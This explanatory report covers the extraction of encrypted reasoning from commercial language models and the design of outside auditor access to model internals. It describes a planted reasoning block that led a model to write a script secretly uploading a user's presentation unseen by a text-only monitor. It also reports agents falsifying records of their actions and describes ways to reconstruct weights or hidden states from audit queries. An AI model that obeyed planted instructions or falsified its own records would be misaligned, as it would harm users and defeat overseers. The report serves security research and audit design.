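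Panfilov and colleagues found that encrypted reasoning blocks at all three providers were interchangeable between sessions and users, and mostly also between models. Providers train their strongest models not to disclose their reasoning, but the cheaper models had weaker safeguards. The researchers could therefore get a cheaper model to write out a stronger model's reasoning without asking the stronger model for it. They did not need the key, because the provider decrypts the block for whichever model continues the conversation.

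Only the companies have the original reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues checked the recovered text by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens each provider bills for. Their blog post with the same title, published by the security company Snyk, reports that the median ratio of recovered to billed length was 1.00 for all three providers, on 120 programming problems per model. Between 82 and 89 per cent of the recovered texts were within 5 per cent of the billed length. A model that invented the text would be unlikely to match the billed length this consistently across problems of very different difficulty. The recovered texts were also about five times as long as the providers' summaries.

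This route gave outsiders with ordinary customer accounts much fuller text than activation decoders usually recover with white-box access. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 long pieces of reasoning would have cost only about $720 at Anthropic's standard prices.

### Other people's secrets

Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can check or continue it. These records can include encrypted blocks that look like harmless random characters. The researchers collected 6,708 records from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks. A language model then searched the recovered text for private information. Excluding benchmark runs, which often contain invented people, it found 704 private items, including 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

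Of the 704 items, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in a block after the user deleted them from the text. Requests to clean up a conversation were a recurring cause, because a model asked to remove passwords first lists them in its reasoning, which adds another copy to the record.

These secrets belonged to real users, whereas most experiments on hidden states use planted ones. Researchers recovered them here too, and deleted the data after classifying and counting it.

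Blocks could also carry instructions. In one test, the researchers placed a block from one model in another model's conversation. The second model treated the planted instruction as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that would secretly upload the user's presentation to an outside server. Neither the user nor a monitor that reads only the visible text would have seen anything suspicious in the conversation.

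### How the companies responded

The researchers informed the providers before publishing their paper in August 2026, and by then their method no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues describe the main change as tying each block to the conversation and the model that produced it. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had begun building short-term mitigations. Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* reports that he also said the researchers had not obtained encryption keys or personal data from Anthropic's own systems. This is compatible with the researchers' findings, since the private data came from records that users had published.

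Panfilov told reporters that some reasoning was still extractable and that a complete fix would require providers to restructure their interfaces. His first claim soon proved true of OpenAI. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, reports that the security company Xint got around OpenAI's August fix and that OpenAI deployed another fix on 23 October.

Better encryption would not hide how long a model reasons. Green put a secret in a model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He made requests that took more or less reasoning depending on the secret, and inferred parts of it from the length of the encrypted blocks or how long the model took to reply. This method is slow, and it worked only on instructions he had written himself. When he looked for the companies' own system prompts, he found that models used through the programming interface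 had none, although they readily made up plausible ones.

### Does stolen reasoning make another model better?

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and competitors can use it to copy a model without permission. Answers alone are useful for this, but written reasoning should be more useful because the new model, or student, can learn each step that led to an answer.

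The best evidence that Panfilov and colleagues cite comes from an experiment by Tingwei Zhang, John X. Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, who worked without any hidden reasoning. They collected answers and reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini for 10,000 questions and trained a model to write reasoning that would fit them. A small Qwen model trained on this reconstructed reasoning solved 76.0 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 68.4 per cent for one trained only on the answers. The gain is clear, but it was measured on only one small model and one subject. The experiment also shows that summaries reveal part of what providers are trying to protect. The genuine reasoning might be more useful, but Panfilov and colleagues did not demonstrate that anyone could use it to build a model as good as the leading ones, as Raymond (2026) points out in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*,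 a Japanese news report.

Whether competitors have distilled Claude on a large scale is disputed. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that one of the companies, Moonshot AI, had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its open-weight model Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. The Chinese government had called similar earlier accusations groundless.

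Panfilov and colleagues used the text they recovered to look for signs of distillation. They gave Kimi K3 the first 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning about a problem, let it finish and measured how many words and short phrases its answer shared with Claude's. Claude's openings raised the overlap score from 0.160 to 0.305 on 15 science and mathematics problems, and from 0.203 to 0.289 on 15 other problems. They hardly changed the score for Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. Openings from Inkling's reasoning had no significant effect on Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 does not simply imitate whatever it receives.

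Kimi K3 evidently responds unusually to Claude's reasoning, but the researchers state that their analysis cannot establish that distillation caused this. The sample is small, and Kimi K3 could have learned Claude's style from text other people had published. Even if Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs, the test does not show whether they included hidden reasoning or how the company obtained them.

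### What each protection costs researchers

Providers can choose between several designs, and outside researchers and auditors lose something with each of them.

| Design | What it makes harder | What researchers and auditors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reasoning on the server | Collecting blocks or reusing them | Records they can store and resume independently of the provider |
| Tie each block to its user, session and model | Reading or reusing other people's blocks | The ability to resume an agent run that someone else published |
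| Show only a summary | Copying the reasoning directly | Reliable evidence of how the model reached its answer |
| Limit word scores | Recovering W | A way to check which model they are testing |

Keeping reasoning on the server removes the block that outsiders could misuse. However, the provider has to store far more data, and customers who want it to retain nothing cannot use this design. An auditor must also rely on the provider to preserve the reasoning for as long as an investigation takes.

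Tying encrypted reasoning blocks to their context hinders researchers relatively little, since they can still continue their own sessions. But it makes ordinary functions harder to build, such as switching models or shortening a long conversation. It also doesn't protect blocks that people published earlier. To protect those, a provider has to retire the old key, and then even the owners of the old sessions can't resume them. A model must also still read its own reasoning to continue a conversation, so a customer may find a way to make it output the text. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as at most "semi-hidden".

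Summaries are the worst option for anyone studying how a model thinks. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. According to the summary, it worked through the triangles systematically. In the recovered reasoning, the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, 60, before doing any calculation. A researcher checking whether the model could solve new problems or had memorised old ones would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the summary. Panfilov and colleagues found many unfaithful summaries, although they had to judge them against text that another model had transcribed.

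A fairly mild restriction on word scores may be enough. Carlini and colleagues found their method about ten times cheaper when a customer could both adjust scores and see probabilities, so a provider could allow either one but not both in the same request. It could also replace adjustable scores with a list of forbidden words. Removing the scores would be a greater loss for auditors, because it would be harder to tell whether the model has changed since a safety test and whether the results still apply. But it would also remove the probabilities that Nazir and colleagues used to recover hidden prompts, which is a good reason for a provider to consider it.

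Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Many more people could then look for deception or faulty logic in it, and competitors would learn less than they would from the newest models. Users could also see and remove their own passwords before publishing a record.

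## Giving outside auditors access to model internals

A provider that hides its model's reasoning and word scores from customers also hides them from outside researchers, unless it gives the researchers separate access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access should include the model's internals. At the time, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access and a little documentation.

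### Why chatting with a model may not be enough

The argument for access starts from the fact that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Testing can therefore reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none. A backdoor, for example, is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it. Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may not carry over to ordinary use either.

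Auditors using black-box tests also can't examine the model separately from the rest of the product. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply. This matters if someone steals the model without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on asking the model why it acted as it did, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't reflect how they reached them.

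With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each number in the input would affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can disturb the hidden states directly. If the model still behaves safely, this is some evidence against faults whose triggers nobody has found. The auditor can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back.

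Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of reading hidden states with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from a model's hidden states whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This reasoning is sound, but a capable model will almost always represent something the user has just said, so an auditor's classifier will succeed without showing whether the model uses the information.

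The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This part of the argument has strong experimental support. In Anthropic's auditing game, the auditors' success depended on access to the training data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditor had, and that access to internals and documents permits much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Neither conclusion implies that reading hidden states always finds more than asking questions, and in the experiments with planted secrets it often found less.

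*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access shows how the system would behave in practice, lets auditors use the same tests regardless of a system's internals, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its position is therefore compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who do not propose that auditors give up black-box testing.

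Some audit questions need more than chat access, as a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. The software researcher James Henry describes it in a blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). In 100 scenarios built to tempt the model, it never took the harmful action, but in over 80 per cent of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered its hidden states away from this suspicion. With some steering directions, the model took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, while random directions had no such effect. Most settings stayed between 0 and 5 per cent, and the worst was no worse than the model's predecessor. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. An auditor with only chat access would have seen no harmful actions in these scenarios and could not have run the steering experiment.

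Developers mainly object that auditors could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under rules that punish disclosure. They add that AI companies' own employees may be the greater danger, because competitors regularly recruit them and gain their knowledge. But Casper and colleagues concede that developers may have less control over visiting AI auditors unless the law provides it, which makes these comparisons less reassuring. A company can dismiss an employee, and the law enforces a financial auditor's duties.

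### What auditors saw in 2026

Outside auditors had more access by early 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought.

METR returned to OpenAI after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access in unusual detail. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and they spoke in some depth with nine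 researchers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, for which OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to request each dataset. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they received the larger set only for the third. Until then they had mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of the agents' project.

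OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. The private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. METR took no payment beyond the credits. It admits that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

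Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators relied mainly on what the agents had written, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. Hidden states would have provided evidence that did not depend on the agents' own account, but they might not have helped much. Henry himself quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and agents.

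The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts in future investigations to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories.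 METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news article, reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

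The restriction on revealing a model's architecture could limit the use of activation decoders, because raw hidden states expose parts of it. Anyone who receives one hidden state can count its numbers, and anyone who receives a full set can also count the model's layers. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold the size of the hidden state for two of its models. A tool that returns words, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, would avoid this particular conflict.

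OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their terms at length.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
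| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

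OpenAI's programme gives assessors much less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The Russian site The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI may also restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property.

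Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose announced task centres on hidden states. Its researchers bring their own analysis platform and receive internal signals from training runs, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* from IT之家. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its work mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, and thezvi thinks it closely resembles contract work. So the outsiders with the clearest access to OpenAI's model internals are not the ones whose main task is to inform the public.

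Evaluators' independence is a problem at Anthropic too. The company chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

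### What the law requires

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may request access to the model through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations or weights, although "other appropriate technical means" could plausibly include a tool for reading hidden states. The power belongs to the Commission, so a non-profit auditor can't use the article to demand access.

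The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists activations, gradients and chains of thought among the things evaluation teams may need access to. Companies sign the code voluntarily. The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation, so a developer could argue that chatting with the model is enough.

Illinois's SB 315 also addresses independent audits. For hidden states, the important part of any audit law is how it defines the auditor's access. If the law only requires an audit, a developer could comply by giving the auditor only a chat window.

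In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reports that the companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. Companies can evidently regard quite narrow access as progress towards the pledge.

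### Four ways to share internals and keep the weights

Auditors can examine a model's hidden states without having a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto" white-box access for arrangements that let auditors run any analysis they like on a model but not copy its weights. The designs below are all meant to provide something like this, and the main risk arises in a different place in each.

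| Design | What leaves the building | Who approves and logs it | What an abusive auditor could still take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on site | Notes, memories and a report | The developer | Know-how about training and design |
| Experiments on a hosted model | Any values the experiment saves | The host, for each experiment | Weights or text pieced together from those values |
| Secure enclave | Results that both sides agreed on | Both sides, before the run | Anything hidden in those results |
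| Fixed menu of queries | Short answers | The developer, when it writes the menu and at each query | Hidden states, if answers can be combined |

**Working on site** gives auditors the most freedom, since they can follow up a surprising result the same afternoon. METR's visits to OpenAI are the best-documented trial, and the results improved with each return visit. The developer controls the computers and can record what the auditors open, which keeps the weights fairly safe. It can't stop auditors from remembering what they see, so this design relies heavily on confidentiality agreements and on rules like those that separate METR's Anthropic team from its colleagues. If the developer can see every file an auditor opens, it can also tell which of its decisions the auditor has begun to doubt.

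**Experiments on hosted models** let auditors work remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American research service based at Northeastern University, works this way. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, for instance to read a hidden state at one layer or change it at another. The service runs the experiment on a large model and returns the values the researcher asked to save. Many researchers can share one copy of a model that none of them could afford to run alone. The service has shown that remote experiments on hidden states are practical, but it hosts open-weight models, so it doesn't have to keep the weights secret.

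A developer of a closed model would have to, and raw hidden states can give weights away. Many steps inside a model simply multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get a new list y. Suppose an auditor can save both lists. In an invented example with two numbers:

x = (1, 0) gives y = (3, 5)
x = (0, 1) gives y = (2, 4)

The first result is the first column of W and the second result is the second column, so the auditor now has the whole table. In general, with the inputs as the columns of X and the outputs as the columns of Y,

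W = Y·X⁻¹

and the auditor needs only as many independent inputs as x has numbers. For a list of 4,096 numbers, a text of about 3,000 words could be enough. Carlini and colleagues could recover only an altered version of a model's last table because they never saw the hidden states that went into it. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction, and also point out that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. A rule that simply forbids the export of weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient.

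Limiting how much data auditors can export helps protect a model's weights but not the text it processes. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, so an auditor limited to one gigabyte a day would need 140 days to copy them directly. One gigabyte could also hold one layer's hidden states for about 61,000 tokens, if each state has 8,192 numbers. That is as much text as a short novel, and an attacker with the weights could often reconstruct it. Auditors who use only their own prompts would learn nothing new this way, but they could recover private text when they investigate real conversations, as they must after an incident.

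Reviewing each experiment before it runs would catch the crudest attempts to extract secrets. To make review less burdensome, Casper and colleagues describe a design in which auditors develop their tests with full access to mock versions of the model and its data, then submit the finished tests to run on the real ones. Some requests will still be both useful and risky. For these, Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object but having someone else decide. Otherwise, the company under audit would have the final say on which experiments are too dangerous.

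**Secure enclaves** use the same kind of protected hardware that some cloud companies offer. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the tests, and neither sees what the other loaded. The hardware gives both a signed fingerprint of the running software, so they can check that it is the program they agreed on. Keeping the tests hidden answers one of Casper and colleagues' complaints, since a developer can't train a model to pass tests the developer hasn't seen.

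However, an enclave protects only what stays inside it. If the program keeps its KV cache in ordinary memory for speed, as some services do, the machine's operator could reconstruct the secret test questions. The enclave also can't check whether the agreed output is harmless. A program that returns a "summary" of 4,000 numbers could be returning an entire hidden state. Because neither side can look inside the enclave, an auditor who gets a puzzling result has to negotiate a new program before investigating it.

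**A fixed menu of queries** exposes the least. The developer might let auditors ask how strongly a certain SAE feature responds to a text, or whether a probe detects suspicion of a test. For routine checks this may be enough, and the developer can log every query and limit how many an auditor sends. The weakness is easy to overlook. Suppose the menu lets auditors supply their own probe weights w and returns the product w·h, a single number. With the hidden state h = (2, 1) from the invented logit-lens example, two queries are enough:

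w = (1, 1) returns 3
w = (1, −1) returns 1

Suppose a hidden state h contains two numbers, and an auditor's queries return their sum, 3, and their difference, 1. Adding the answers gives 4, which is twice the first number, and subtracting them gives 2, which is twice the second. For a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent queries of this kind would recover all of it, apart from rounding. The developer therefore has to choose the exact probes in advance, not only the type of question. But then the auditor can look only for problems the developer has already thought of, and an audit should be able to find others.

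### What an audit's results can give away

Even a harmless-looking result can reveal more than intended. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions. Such explanations might show a bank customer which facts counted most in a loan refusal, or the smallest change that would have led to approval. The attackers used them to copy the model, find out whether a person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct private records.

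Some explanations contain the model's parameters almost openly. Suppose a lender scores applicants with an invented formula:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt

If a model scores applications by adding two inputs with weights of 3 and −2, an explanation that reports how much the score changes with each input is (3, −2), which reveals both weights. An outsider who saw only approvals and refusals would need many applications to estimate them. One explanation reveals less of a larger model, but explanations still make it easier to copy. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Milli and colleagues copied a small image classifier to 95 per cent accuracy without seeing its parameters, using 10 explanations of this type, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the label.

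To judge how much an explanation leaks, Oksuz and colleagues compare the same attacker with and without it:

Δ = success with the explanation − success without it

If a hypothetical attacker can imitate 80 per cent of a model's decisions before reading an audit report and 93 per cent after, the report adds 13 percentage points. Many studies also change other parts of the attack, so their results do not isolate the report's effect.

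An attacker can exploit explanations that were given to other people. In one attack in the survey, the attacker first collects explanations of their own records and learns how the explanations relate to the private inputs. They then obtain reports about other customers and infer those customers' data. Limiting the attacker's queries does little to prevent this, because the reports they need have already left the system. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that such reports are themselves sensitive data, and find that no defence works everywhere. In one experiment, slightly altering the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

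The attacks that copy models mostly target image classifiers and models of tabular data, so the figures don't apply to audits of language models. The mechanism does, and some outputs of these audits reveal more than a list of important inputs would. A natural language autoencoder's description can quote a user's message. A verbatim excerpt of reasoning may help a competitor train its own model, which helps explain why OpenAI limited the excerpts in METR's report. If an auditor publishes a trained probe so that others can check the result, people who want to avoid detection can practise evading it.

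An auditor can reduce these risks by testing a draft report as an attacker would and by giving the raw evidence only to people who need to check it. Both measures make the report less useful to everyone else. A reader who sees only that a probe found no sign of deception, without the examples or the error rate, has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for access.

### Nobody to ask permission from

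All these controls depend on one party running the model and deciding who may examine it. The developer can restrict entry to the building, review experiments or limit which queries are available because the auditor has no other copy of the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy, and their use of it is logged only if they choose to log it. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot observe what people do on their own machines.

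A developer also can't reverse the decision to publish weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate. The controls that matter for an open-weight model are therefore the ones its developer applies before release, such as filtering the training data or deciding not to publish.

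The same openness means that outside auditors, unlike those studying closed models, need no invitation, can publish without the developer's approval, and can let anyone repeat their work. The remaining obstacle is cost. Henry points out that anyone may examine Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes of memory, and few independent auditors own machines that can run a model of that size.
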